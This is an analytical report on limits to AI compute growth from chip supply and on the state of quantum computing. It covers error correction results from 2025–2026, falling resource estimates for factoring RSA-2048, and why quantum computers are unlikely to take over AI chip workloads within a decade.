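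This room for growth will run out sooner if several developers use it at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, or roughly 40 to 50% of the compute then in operation.

Suppose the five companies started with 40% of the world's compute and each quadrupled its own every year. Their share would reach 80% in the first half of 2028 if the world's compute tripled each year, and in mid-2027 if it grew 2.5-fold each year. Their share is unlikely to rise much further, because other companies also need chips for work such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people.

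After that point, the leading developers could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too. Epoch AI calculates that this would require companies to more than double their capital spending every year, even as chips' performance per dollar improves. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A developer can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two in 2025, so moving all of it to research would about double its R&D compute, equal to six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. But that would give up nearly all the revenue that helps pay for new chips, so a realistic shift is much smaller. Raising research's share from 50% to 60% would add a fifth to R&D compute, or about seven weeks' growth.

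A company that spends 10% of its R&D compute on the final training run, as OpenAI did in 2024, could make that run five times bigger without new chips by raising the share to 50%. But this would cut its compute for experiments by almost half, and later models would be worse if progress depends on those experiments.

AI researchers also compete for chips within each company. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase, but it shows how quickly research can start to use up compute that would otherwise serve customers.

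### Whether AI could ease the chip shortage

AI could help make more or better chips, but most of the delay comes from physical processes. The table shows the estimated time for each route, based on typical industry lead times.

| Route | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Time until compute increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software for existing chips | Writing and tuning code | Testing on working systems | Days to months |
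| Higher yields in existing factories | Tracing defects to their cause | About four months from the start of a die to a finished chip | Several months to a year |
| New chip designs | Circuit design and checking | Test chips, fabrication, packaging and installation | One to two years |
| New factories | Planning and fixing early defects | Construction and machine installation | Two to three years |
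| More EUV machines | Designing parts and finding flaws | Expanding suppliers and training specialists | Several years |

Software is the fastest way for AI to make up for slower chip growth because an improvement can reach millions of installed chips at once. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut language models' training time by 1%. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year gets the same benefit from new chips in less than three days. Today's models are much stronger and may find bigger savings, but AI would need many such discoveries to offset a significant slowdown in chip supply.

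Improving yields can raise chip output only until every die works. If 40 of the 65 Rubin dies on a wafer work now, which is only a guess, perfect yields would give about 60% more working dies from the same wafers. That gain would be large, but it could happen only once. TSMC's packaging yields are already so high that improving them would add almost nothing.

A new design could help more, since faster connections between chips have already produced large gains without finer manufacturing. But AI can shorten only part of the process. Suppose a chip takes 12 months to design and another 15 to test, manufacture and install in volume. If AI made design ten times as fast, the total would fall from 27 months to about 16. A hundredfold speedup in design would save only about one more month.

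Factories and lithography machines respond most slowly. Once a factory is built, AI might shorten the search for defects that delays volume production. But concrete would still need time to set, and Zeiss would still have to polish the mirrors for lithography machines. A factory whose planning began at the end of 2026 would probably add few chips before 2029, even with excellent AI engineers. By then the leading developers may already have taken all the chips they can from others.

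## The state of quantum hardware

The best quantum computers of 2026 can run about 1,500 operations before errors become likely to spoil the result, according to measurements of machines from Google, IBM and Quantinuum in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number, which would break a common form of encryption, would take about 250 million operations on the same scale. At the recent pace of improvement, machines without error correction would not close this gap until 2050 to 2070. Error correction could close it much sooner, and it now works in small experiments.

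### Why qubits make errors

A transistor represents a bit with one of two voltages far enough apart that a small disturbance doesn't change the bit. A qubit's state depends on weights that vary continuously, and stray fields, heat and imprecise control pulses all shift them slightly. The resulting errors are combinations of bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which reverse the sign of one weight. A qubit can also leak into a state that represents neither 0 nor 1.

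Quantinuum's Helios, which uses 98 barium ions as qubits, has some of the lowest error rates. *Molecular energies from sparse quantum prolate diagonalization on a trapped-ion quantum processor* (2026) reports average error rates of 0.0025% for one-qubit operations, 0.079% for two-qubit operations, and 0.048% for preparing and measuring a qubit. At 0.079%, the chance of no error is 45% over 1,000 two-qubit operations and about 0.04% over 10,000.

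Researchers can detect errors and throw away the runs that contain them. This works for short calculations, but the share of error-free runs shrinks exponentially as calculations get longer. Long calculations therefore need errors to be corrected during the run.

### Error correction and the threshold

A quantum computer finds errors in a logical qubit by entangling groups of its many physical qubits with extra qubits and measuring only the extras (Troyer, Nayak and Martinis, *Scalable logical qubits*, 2026). Measuring the physical qubits directly would destroy the superposition. The results from the extra qubits, called syndromes, reveal errors without revealing the state of the logical qubit. An ordinary computer, called the decoder, uses them to work out which errors probably occurred and how to correct them. The machine repeats this cycle throughout the calculation.

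The extra qubits make errors too. If physical qubits fail too often, a larger code adds more errors than it removes. The error threshold is the physical error rate below which a larger code helps. For the surface code, which lays qubits out on a flat grid and needs connections only between neighbours, the threshold is roughly 0.7 to 1.1%, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026). Below the threshold,

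logical error rate ≈ (p ÷ p_threshold)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and d is the code distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without detection. Logical errors therefore fall exponentially as the distance grows. A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits for each logical qubit.

Troyer and colleagues expect the most demanding applications to need more than 1,000 logical qubits with an error rate of 10^−15 or better. If p is 0.1% and the threshold is 1%, their ratio is 0.1, so the exponent has to be 15 and the distance 29. Each logical qubit then takes 2 × 29² − 1 = 1,681 physical qubits. The table repeats the calculation for other error rates.

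| Physical error rate | Distance needed for 10^−15 | Physical qubits per logical qubit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 19,601 |
| 0.1% | 29 | 1,681 |
| 0.01% | 15 | 449 |

These numbers are rough because the relation leaves out a constant factor. But cutting the physical error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% makes the machine almost twelve times smaller, so improving qubits can help far more than adding them.

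A quantum computer also has to calculate with its logical qubits. The easiest operations to protect from errors are the Clifford gates, but an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these gates. A useful quantum calculation also needs another kind of operation, usually the T gate, which most designs apply using specially prepared qubits called magic states. Making good magic states takes many physical qubits and a lot of time.

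### The leading results of 2025 and 2026

| Machine | Date | Task | Treatment of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | October 2025 | Simulating how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system | Neither corrected nor detected with a code |
| IBM Boston | July 2026 | Sampling random bit strings | Detected; about 0.04% of runs kept |
| Quantinuum Helios | September 2026 | Storing logical qubits and running Clifford gates | Corrected |
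| Quantinuum Helios | October 2026 | The same, with larger codes | Corrected after the run |
| Google Willow | October 2026 | Preparing magic states | Detected; about 8% of attempts kept |
| Atom Computing | 2026 | Storing quantum information over several rounds | Corrected |

Helios has the lowest logical error rate. In October, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026, *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*) stored logical qubits for 20 cycles in colour codes, which are related to the surface code but make Clifford gates easier. The error rate per cycle was 550 in a million at distance 3, 38 at distance 5 and about 5 at distance 7, so each step up in distance cut errors roughly twelvefold. The distance 7 figure comes from only 3 failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million.

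The team also ran random Clifford gates on two logical qubits. The error rate per gate was 0.007% at distance 5, compared with 0.095% on bare physical qubits. A month earlier, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) had reported 0.028% per gate on Helios with a more compact code, and about 46 errors per million storage cycles.

If the twelvefold improvement continued, a colour code of distance 25 would reach an error rate of 10^−15 with 937 physical qubits per logical qubit. Rare faults that hit many qubits at once could end the trend before that point. Helios is too small to test the trend much further. One logical qubit at distance 7 takes 73 of its 98 ions, so there isn't room for a second.

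None of these Helios tests included T gates. Proctor and colleagues included them in a separate Helios experiment, which protected up to eight logical qubits with a seven-qubit code. The protected qubits could run circuits of only 40 operations, compared with 1,504 for unprotected qubits on the same machine. The researchers chose that code for its simplicity, so a better one should allow more operations, but error correction does not yet improve a complete calculation.

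In December 2024, Google's Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits, stored a logical qubit in a surface code of distance 7. Each step up in distance roughly halved the error rate, a much smaller gain than on Helios. Thailand Business News' *Quantinuum Breaks Error-Correction World Record by 10x*, a repost of a Quantinuum press release, puts Helios's error rate 100 times below the best that Google has published.

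Google's magic-state result of October 2026 addresses the part the Helios tests left out. According to Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker*, the states had a fidelity (closeness to the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.9999, and the new method reduced errors about 40-fold. Google discarded 92% of its attempts, but this does much less harm than discarding whole calculations, because a machine can prepare magic states in advance and use only the good ones.

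IBM and the University of Chicago detected errors but did not correct them in their July demonstration, although IBM (2026) called the method error correction. The task was to produce random bit strings with probabilities set by a particular circuit. It has no practical use, but the researchers expected it to be extremely hard for ordinary computers. IBM announced a version with 70 logical qubits that took about 15 minutes. A later version, described in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026), encoded 64 logical qubits in 76 physical ones. Throwing away faulty runs raised the fidelity of a test circuit 131-fold but produced usable results 990 times more slowly.

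Ordinary computers soon matched IBM's experiment. The first version arranged its qubits in a line, which let other researchers simulate it with about 159 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100. IBM's team then switched to a ring. In November, *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reported sampling the ring version on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer. The GPU samples had a guaranteed fidelity of at least 0.908, while IBM's had 0.349.

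The error checks had made the circuit easier to simulate. IBM's team could add T gates only in places the checks did not cover, and most of those places were near the end, where T gates add little work for a classical computer. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers. The posted circuits therefore no longer demonstrate an advantage over GPUs, but the experiment is still good evidence that error detection can make a deep circuit much more accurate.

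Neutral-atom machines, which hold single atoms in focused laser beams, have also corrected errors. *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), a review, describes a 2.14-fold improvement from enlarging a surface code to distance 5. The largest system so far ran up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4, which can correct one error but only detect a second. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), another review, reports that Atom Computing's logical errors also fell as it enlarged its code.

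Counts of logical qubits can be misleading. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms in September 2026, but their distance-2 code can only detect errors, not correct them (Ivezic, 2026, *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*). Helios has room for only one of its best logical qubits, but that one is much closer to what a long calculation needs.

### Comparing the main types of hardware

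The figures below come from the benchmark by Proctor and colleagues, who did not test neutral atoms, and from the studies of individual machines.

| | Superconducting circuits | Trapped ions | Neutral atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for one correction cycle | About 1 microsecond | Milliseconds | Several milliseconds so far |
| Error rate of two-qubit operations | About 0.18% (IBM Boston) | 0.079% (Helios) | Around 0.1% |
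| Largest successful benchmark circuit | 216 operations (Willow), 204 (IBM) | 1,504 operations (Helios) | Not tested |
| Benchmark operations per second | 20 million (Willow), 310,000 (IBM) | 303 (Helios) | Not tested |
| Which qubits can interact directly | Neighbours | Any pair, after moving ions | Any pair, after moving atoms |

Helios can run circuits about seven times as large as Willow's, but Willow is about 66,000 times as fast. Helios can run larger circuits partly because any two of its qubits can interact directly. A superconducting chip like Willow has to pass information between distant qubits through the ones in between, and each extra operation can introduce an error.

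Speed matters more as calculations get longer. A calculation that takes five days with a cycle of 1 microsecond would take almost 14 years with a cycle of 1 millisecond, unless the slower machine did more work in parallel, which takes more qubits. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate that a machine with the faster cycle could factor a 2,048-bit number in about a month with 100,000 qubits. A machine with the slower cycle and the same error rate would need 9.5 million.

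Superconducting qubits are difficult to scale because each one needs control signals inside a refrigerator, and manufactured circuits are never perfectly alike. Ions of the same kind are identical, but Helios has to shuttle its ions through eight zones to perform two-qubit operations. Neutral atoms look like the easiest qubits to add. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that experimenters have trapped 6,100 atomic qubits at once. But nobody has computed with an array that large, and precise two-qubit operations have so far covered regions of only a few hundred atoms.

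### How the requirements for code-breaking have fallen

RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can factor the product of two large primes. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that could do this efficiently. The task hasn't changed since then, so estimates of the hardware it requires show how much the methods have improved. In 2010 the estimate for a 2,048-bit number was about a billion physical qubits, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

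Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced this to 20 million by combining better arithmetic with several earlier improvements to the algorithm. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, kept the same hardware assumptions and got below 1 million with three changes:

- Arithmetic on remainders replaced arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers. For example, a machine can represent 99 by its remainders after division by 13 and 17, which are 8 and 14. With thousands of small primes and some rounding, this cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400.
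- A denser code stored the logical qubits that were waiting to be used.
- A cheaper way of making magic states, the one Google demonstrated in 2026, took up less of the machine.

The new method needs more operations, so the calculation takes days instead of hours.

In February 2026, Webster and colleagues replaced the surface code with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between more distant qubits. Cain and colleagues used even denser codes, which suit machines that use atoms as qubits because lasers can move the atoms next to each other. They found that 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would be enough for the calculation, but it would probably take years. With 102,000 atoms, it would take 97 days.

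*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) lowered the estimate to 22,593 qubits in October. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to make bit flips extremely rare, so the error-correcting code mostly has to correct phase flips. But the estimate assumes that each qubit flips only about once in 100 years, far less often than anyone has measured. If each qubit flipped once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

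In November, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) used Gidney's hardware assumptions and presented a way to look up values for several primes at once. This roughly halved the number of resource-intensive logical gates, but shortened the calculation only from 3.1 days to 2.7. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to search for circuits with even fewer of these gates.

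| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Assumed cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 1 microsecond |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | 1 microsecond |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 1 microsecond |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 1 millisecond |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.1 days | 1 microsecond |
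| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | 1 microsecond |

The fall from 20 million qubits to 1 million came entirely from better methods. The reduction is smaller, at 60%, when measured in qubit-days, which count time as well as qubits. The 2019 design would use 6.7 million qubit-days and the November 2026 design about 2.7 million. The estimates below 1 million qubits depend on more demanding hardware, such as longer connections or almost perfect protection against bit flips. All of these designs exist only on paper, and the machines that Proctor and colleagues tested had between 56 and 156 qubits.

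### Roadmaps and their record

Quantum Brief lists 50 milestones from 21 companies. By its count, companies have delivered 27 and missed the date for 2, and 21 are still open.

The list is a poor test of companies' forecasts, even though the record looks excellent. For several delivered milestones, including Willow's error correction and Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms, the company's announcement was its presentation of the finished result, so there was no forecast to test. Some open targets can't slip because they have no deadline. These include Google's goals, announced in 2023, of a logical qubit with one error in a million and a machine with a million physical qubits.

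Companies have also found it easier to add qubits than to make them useful. IBM delivered Condor, a processor with 1,121 qubits, in 2023. IBM's demonstration in July 2026 used fewer than 80 qubits on a 156-qubit chip, because accuracy limited it more than the number of qubits did.

Quantinuum is aiming to build a fault-tolerant computer, one that calculates reliably despite errors, by 2029. In 2025 IBM promised a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029, but Gidney's factoring method would need seven times as many. The Helios result of October 2026 makes Quantinuum's goal more plausible, since it comes within a factor of about five of Google's target error rate of one in a million. Going from one such logical qubit to hundreds will still take a far larger machine.

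### What quantum computers need from suppliers

Superconducting qubits work only at a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero. Dilution refrigerators reach this temperature by circulating a mixture of ordinary helium and helium-3, a rare isotope. Most helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that governments keep mainly for nuclear weapons, so suppliers can't quickly produce more when demand rises. Because refrigerators reuse their helium-3, a shortage would delay new machines more than it would affect existing ones.

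Ion and neutral-atom machines don't need helium-3, but they depend on precise lasers. Helios uses three wavelengths just to bring leaked ions back into use. Neutral-atom machines need intense light for two-qubit operations, and Cain and colleagues say current experiments waste almost all of it because the laser runs continuously, while each operation lasts about 200 nanoseconds and the next one comes at least 200 microseconds later. Sweeping the beam across other atoms between operations could let one laser serve up to a thousand times as many atoms.

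Manufacturers make superconducting qubits and ion traps on wafers, using many of the same techniques as for ordinary chips. The features are much larger than those on a 3nm chip, so production doesn't require EUV machines and barely competes with AI for advanced wafers. The difficulty is making many qubits that all work well together. *Fabless Quantum Chip Design and Commercial Production* (2026) lists parallel readout, stable calibration and system-wide error management as requirements for going from a few good qubits to many logical ones. The control electronics for these tasks are ordinary chips.

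Decoding also requires ordinary processors. Two neural-network decoders that Lavasani and colleagues tested on an Nvidia H100 took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per cycle, which is fast enough for trapped-ion machines. A superconducting machine produces new data every microsecond, so it needs a decoder hundreds of times as fast, or many decoders working in parallel.

Quantum computers need few GPUs by AI standards. If each of the 1,400 logical qubits in a slow factoring machine needed its own H100, those H100s would make up about one ten-thousandth of the AI compute sold in 2025. Quantum computers are therefore unlikely to worsen the AI chip shortage, but their builders still have to compete with AI companies for GPUs.

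## Whether quantum computers could do the work of AI chips

Quantum computers are unlikely to take over the main work of AI chips in the next decade. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Quantum algorithms save only a modest number of operations on this task, and quantum computers perform each operation far more slowly. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) surveys the algorithms that might speed up AI and concludes that hardware trends alone would not make them useful for deep learning within a decade or two. The strongest contrary result is an April 2026 proof that quantum computers can do some kinds of machine learning with exponentially less memory.

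### The break-even calculation

Gundlach and colleagues compared how many operations one dollar buys on a quantum computer and on an AI chip. IBM charged $1.60 a second for a 27-qubit superconducting processor. Such processors perform about 2 million operations a second. Error correction would slow them about a hundredfold, leaving roughly 10^4 reliable operations per dollar. Operating on several qubits at once raises this to about 10^5. An Nvidia H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour and performs up to 2 × 10^15 operations a second by the study's figures, so a dollar buys about 10^18 operations.

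The quantum computer is therefore about 10^13 times slower for the same money. Slower gates account for a factor of about 10^3, error correction for 10^2, and the GPU's greater parallelism per dollar for 10^8.

A quantum algorithm can make up for this only by needing far fewer operations. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches an unsorted list of N items in about √N steps, while an ordinary computer needs about N. The costs are equal when

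10^13 × √N = N, so √N = 10^13 and N = 10^26.

A computation of 10^26 operations is about a fifth the size of Grok 4's training run. On H100s it would cost around $100 million. The quantum computer would cost the same and, at 10^5 operations a second, would take about three years.

The estimate of 10^13 is rough, and in some ways it favours the quantum computer. The price is for a processor too small to hold one well-protected logical qubit, and the comparison treats one quantum gate as equal to one floating-point operation, although multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes hundreds of gates. On the other hand, IBM's price was for an early machine, and prices could fall a lot. The table shows how large a problem would have to be for a quantum computer to break even with a smaller slowdown or a larger algorithmic advantage. Like the study, it ignores constant factors.

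| Slowdown | √N steps instead of N | Fourth root of N instead of N | log N instead of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 10^10 | 10^20 | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^11 |
| 10^7 | 10^14 | 2 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^8 |

Going from a square-root to a fourth-root algorithm lowers the threshold as much as making the hardware about 20,000 times better.

### Matrix multiplication, attention, search and clustering

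Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about N^3 multiplications by the usual method. The quantum method that Gundlach and colleagues studied takes about N^2 ÷ ε steps, where ε is the error the user can accept. No method can take fewer than N^2 steps, because the answer contains N^2 numbers. Even ignoring ε, the quantum method breaks even with the usual one only once the matrices have 10^13 rows. The matrices in Llama 3 405B, a large language model Meta released in 2024, have about 16,000 rows.

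At that size, an H100 running at its 16-bit peak would finish in about 9 milliseconds and cost less than a thousandth of a cent. The quantum computer would need about 270 million steps, which would take about 45 minutes and cost around $2,700. An answer accurate to within 1% could take the quantum computer a hundred times longer.

In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent for ordinary algorithms is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*. Gundlach and colleagues had noted that most researchers expected ordinary algorithms to get close to N^2 steps eventually. Because they cannot, quantum computers keep a theoretical advantage of N^(1/4) over any ordinary algorithm. For a matrix with 16,000 rows, that is a factor of about 11, which is tiny compared with a slowdown of 10^13.

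The attention mechanism, which a language model uses to relate each token to the others, has a similar problem. For N tokens, the standard calculation takes time proportional to N^2. If each token has strong links to only a few others, a quantum algorithm can reduce this to about N^1.5. For a million tokens, the speedup is at most a factor of a thousand.

Developers could use quantum search to choose hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that it would be worthwhile only with at least about 10^24 combinations to try, while the largest search they knew of had tried several hundred. Grover's algorithm also fails easily when results are noisy, and training the same network twice with different random choices gives slightly different results. For choosing actions in reinforcement learning, quantum search would be worthwhile only with more than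 10^20 options.

Clustering is the most promising of these tasks. Developers use it to group similar documents so they can remove duplicates and select good training data. The running time of a quantum version of k-means, a common clustering method, barely depends on the number of items. At a slowdown of 10^13, it would break even at about 5 × 10^14 items, only 50 times the 10^13 tokens in the language-model datasets that the study considered. But it works only if the data fall into well-separated clusters and the machine can read all the data in superposition. Clustering is also a small part of building a model, so the main benefit would be better training data.

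More qubits would not change these findings much. For most of the algorithms, the number of qubits needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem size, so running time becomes the limit before the number of qubits does. Faster gates would help much more. Photonic quantum computers, which use light, might provide them, but these machines have other, less well understood problems. GPU progress could also stall in the 2030s, which would let quantum computers catch up. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions one at a time, the break-even date for matrix multiplication almost always stayed beyond 2050.

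### Loading data and reading answers

Many quantum algorithms assume that the machine can look up many stored items at once. Quantum random-access memory (QRAM) would do this by taking a superposition of addresses and attaching the right item to each address. Without it, a machine has to load the data one item at a time. At 10^5 operations a second, loading 10^13 tokens would take about three years even if each token took only one operation.

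The best-known design, bucket-brigade QRAM, sends each address through a tree of switches. The number of switches a lookup activates grows roughly as log N, where N is the number of items, but the device still needs about N switches. Correcting errors in all of them takes work proportional to N on every lookup, which removes the advantage. Skipping error correction works only if the switches are accurate enough. Grover's algorithm makes about √N lookups, so a search of 10^12 items would need error rates well below one in a million, far lower than today's gates achieve. Some other algorithms make fewer lookups and could tolerate more errors.

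Jaques and Rattew (2025), in *QRAM*, conclude that no existing proposal is likely to lead to a passive QRAM that uses few resources and scales to large sizes, though they don't claim this is impossible. Active designs use energy or control on every switch, so one with a trillion switches needs a huge amount of ordinary electronics to run it. Those electronics could often solve the original problem directly.

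Reading out the result is also difficult, because a measurement returns only one bit per qubit. A quantum computer is therefore much better at computing some property of a large result than at outputting all of it. But training has to output a full set of weights, which can contain a trillion numbers.

Both problems affect HHL, a 2009 algorithm by Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd that many proposals for quantum machine learning use. HHL solves Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b a known list of numbers and x the unknown list. With n unknowns, its running time grows with log n, while an ordinary algorithm's grows at least as fast as n. This exponential advantage depends on several conditions.

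| Condition for HHL's advantage | Difficulty for AI |
|---|---|
| The machine can quickly turn b into a quantum state | This usually requires QRAM |
| Each row of A has few nonzero entries | In language models, a row often has thousands |
| A has a low condition number, so small errors in b cause only small errors in x | Nothing guarantees this in neural-network training |
| The user needs only a summary of x | Training needs every weight |
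| A has high rank, meaning that a few patterns can't describe it | Otherwise an ordinary algorithm can do nearly as well |

Researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks with HHL. One proposal requires very sparse weights and small training steps. Another, for very wide networks, can produce a trained network's answers but not its weights, so the user would need the quantum computer for every answer. Another approach, which does not use HHL, saves work in proportion to the number of connections per neuron. That number is about 16,000 in Llama 3 405B, again far too small to offset the slowdown.

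### Dequantization

Some quantum speedups have disappeared because researchers found better algorithms for ordinary computers. In 2017 Kerenidis and Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products from a table of users' preferences, which seemed to offer an exponential speedup on a practical problem. Ewin Tang then showed that an ordinary computer could do nearly as well if it had a comparable way of reading the data.

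Tang's method relies on random sampling. The quantum algorithm required a data structure for quickly preparing a quantum state in which large entries have large weights. The same structure lets an ordinary computer pick entries at random, choosing large ones more often. A few types of taste explain most of a preference table, so a modest sample is enough to find them, however many users there are. Other researchers extended this approach, called dequantization, to several machine learning tasks and to low-rank linear systems.

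A smaller quantum advantage remains. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) describes it with a number ρ that is small when a few patterns dominate the matrix and large when many matter equally. If accuracy and condition number stay fixed, quantum algorithms need about ρ lookups and the best ordinary ones need about ρ^4. The paper proves that no ordinary algorithm with this kind of access can do much better than ρ^4 in the worst case. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol discovered the main proof.

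A fourth-power gap is more useful than a quadratic one. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite two earlier studies that concluded quadratic speedups would be too small for a practical advantage, at least on early error-corrected machines. But with a slowdown of 10^13, even a fourth-power gap requires ρ^4 = 10^13 × ρ to break even, or a ρ of about 21,500. A matrix with that ρ has at least 460 million rows and columns, or about 2 × 10^17 entries, and the machine would need all of them in QRAM. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that QRAM's errors might limit some algorithms to around 10^12 items.

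### Quantum neural networks

A quantum neural network replaces the layers of an ordinary network with adjustable quantum operations. It might efficiently represent some patterns that ordinary networks can't represent efficiently, and it could avoid part of the loading problem by keeping intermediate results in quantum form.

Training one is often difficult because of barren plateaus, regions where changing any setting barely affects the result. Training follows the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each setting, and on a barren plateau the gradient shrinks exponentially as the machine grows. A quantum computer estimates the gradient from repeated measurements, and the sampling error shrinks only with the square root of their number, so detecting a gradient of one in a million takes around a trillion runs.

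Gundlach and colleagues cite benchmarks in which many quantum networks showed no advantage over ordinary ones. These tests are weak evidence about large machines, because researchers could only run small networks or simulate them. Deep learning also worked long before theory could explain it. But quantum networks still have to load ordinary data, and nobody has shown they would be better at language.

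### A quantum advantage in memory

*Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called quantum oracle sketching, which avoids QRAM by never storing the dataset. The method builds a quantum lookup from a stream of ordinary samples.

Suppose there are four items, each labelled 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that flips the sign of the weight of every item labelled 1, all in one step. Samples arrive at random, such as "item 3 has label 1". If the label is 1, the machine rotates the phase of that item's weight by a hundredth of a half turn. It then discards the sample, whatever the label. After 400 samples, each item has come up about 100 times. The phases of the weights of items labelled 1 have rotated by about half a turn, which flips the sign of those weights, and the other weights haven't changed.

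The result is approximate because some items come up more often than others, but the error shrinks as the samples accumulate. One lookup among N items with error ε takes about N ÷ ε samples. An algorithm that makes Q lookups needs

number of samples ≈ N × Q^2 ÷ ε

because it has to build Q lookups and make each one Q times as accurate. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the Q^2.

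The quantum computer's advantage is in memory. Thirty qubits can index a billion items, and the whole calculation needs only modestly more qubits. To get the result out, the quantum computer repeatedly prepares and measures a state that represents the solution, and an ordinary computer turns the measurements into a compact model that can classify new examples.

The paper proves that ordinary computers can't match this. For classifying items with D features, the quantum computer's memory grows only as a power of log D. An ordinary machine given the same number of samples fails if its memory grows no faster than D^0.99. The proof uses hard cases that scatter each useful piece of information across long stretches of data, so a machine with too little memory loses one part before the next arrives. Similar results hold for solving linear systems and for dimension reduction, which summarises many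 features in a few numbers. These results don't rest on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, an ordinary machine with too little memory also needs vastly more samples.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory saving for real data by simulating the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single blood cells. The method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits. For the same accuracy, ordinary streaming algorithms needed about 10^4 times as much memory, and methods that store the data needed about 10^6 times as much. The researchers predicted the accuracy of the quantum circuits from the mathematical guarantees, because the full circuits were too large to simulate.

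These ratios count one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, but a logical qubit takes far more hardware. For these datasets, 60 logical qubits would replace a million times as many stored numbers. Those 60 million numbers fit in 240 megabytes at four bytes each, less than a thousandth of a Rubin GPU's HBM. The 60 logical qubits would take about 100,000 physical qubits in a surface code with a physical error rate of 0.1%, and nobody can build such a machine yet.

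The saving grows with the size of the data, but so does the time needed. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post about the work, points out that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and a processing time on the same scale. The quantum computer has to read about N samples one after another. An ordinary computer with enough memory to store the data needs a similar number of steps, but each step is much faster.

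The method looks most useful where data arrive too fast to store. The Large Hadron Collider produces petabytes of data an hour and keeps perhaps one event in 100,000. A quantum processor that could keep up with the stream might find a pattern in the events that are now discarded.

Training a language model is very different from training the paper's classifier, which draws a single flat boundary between two groups, such as positive and negative reviews. A language model passes each token through dozens of nonlinear layers and must give a probability for every possible next token. The exponential saving also depends on the answer fitting in a small model, while a language model needs its billions of weights to store what it has learned about the world. Quantum Frontiers says the results do not yet imply immediate usefulness for large language models.

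Experts outside the team have accepted the theory more readily than its practical value. In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tested a version in which an ordinary computer prepares the circuits in advance, because current quantum computers generally can't take in new data during a run. The task was to match related DNA sequences. In an idealised simulation, 8,192 samples, about half the number of short segments in the data, were enough to match 99% of sequences correctly.

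But the circuits were far too long for today's machines. For a smaller test with eight sequences and 1,024 samples, even the shortest circuit needed 398,000 two-qubit gates, while the best current machines can manage roughly 1,500 operations. Preparing the circuits in advance also gives up the memory advantage, since an ordinary computer has to store them. Markidis concludes that the method is not practical on current hardware.

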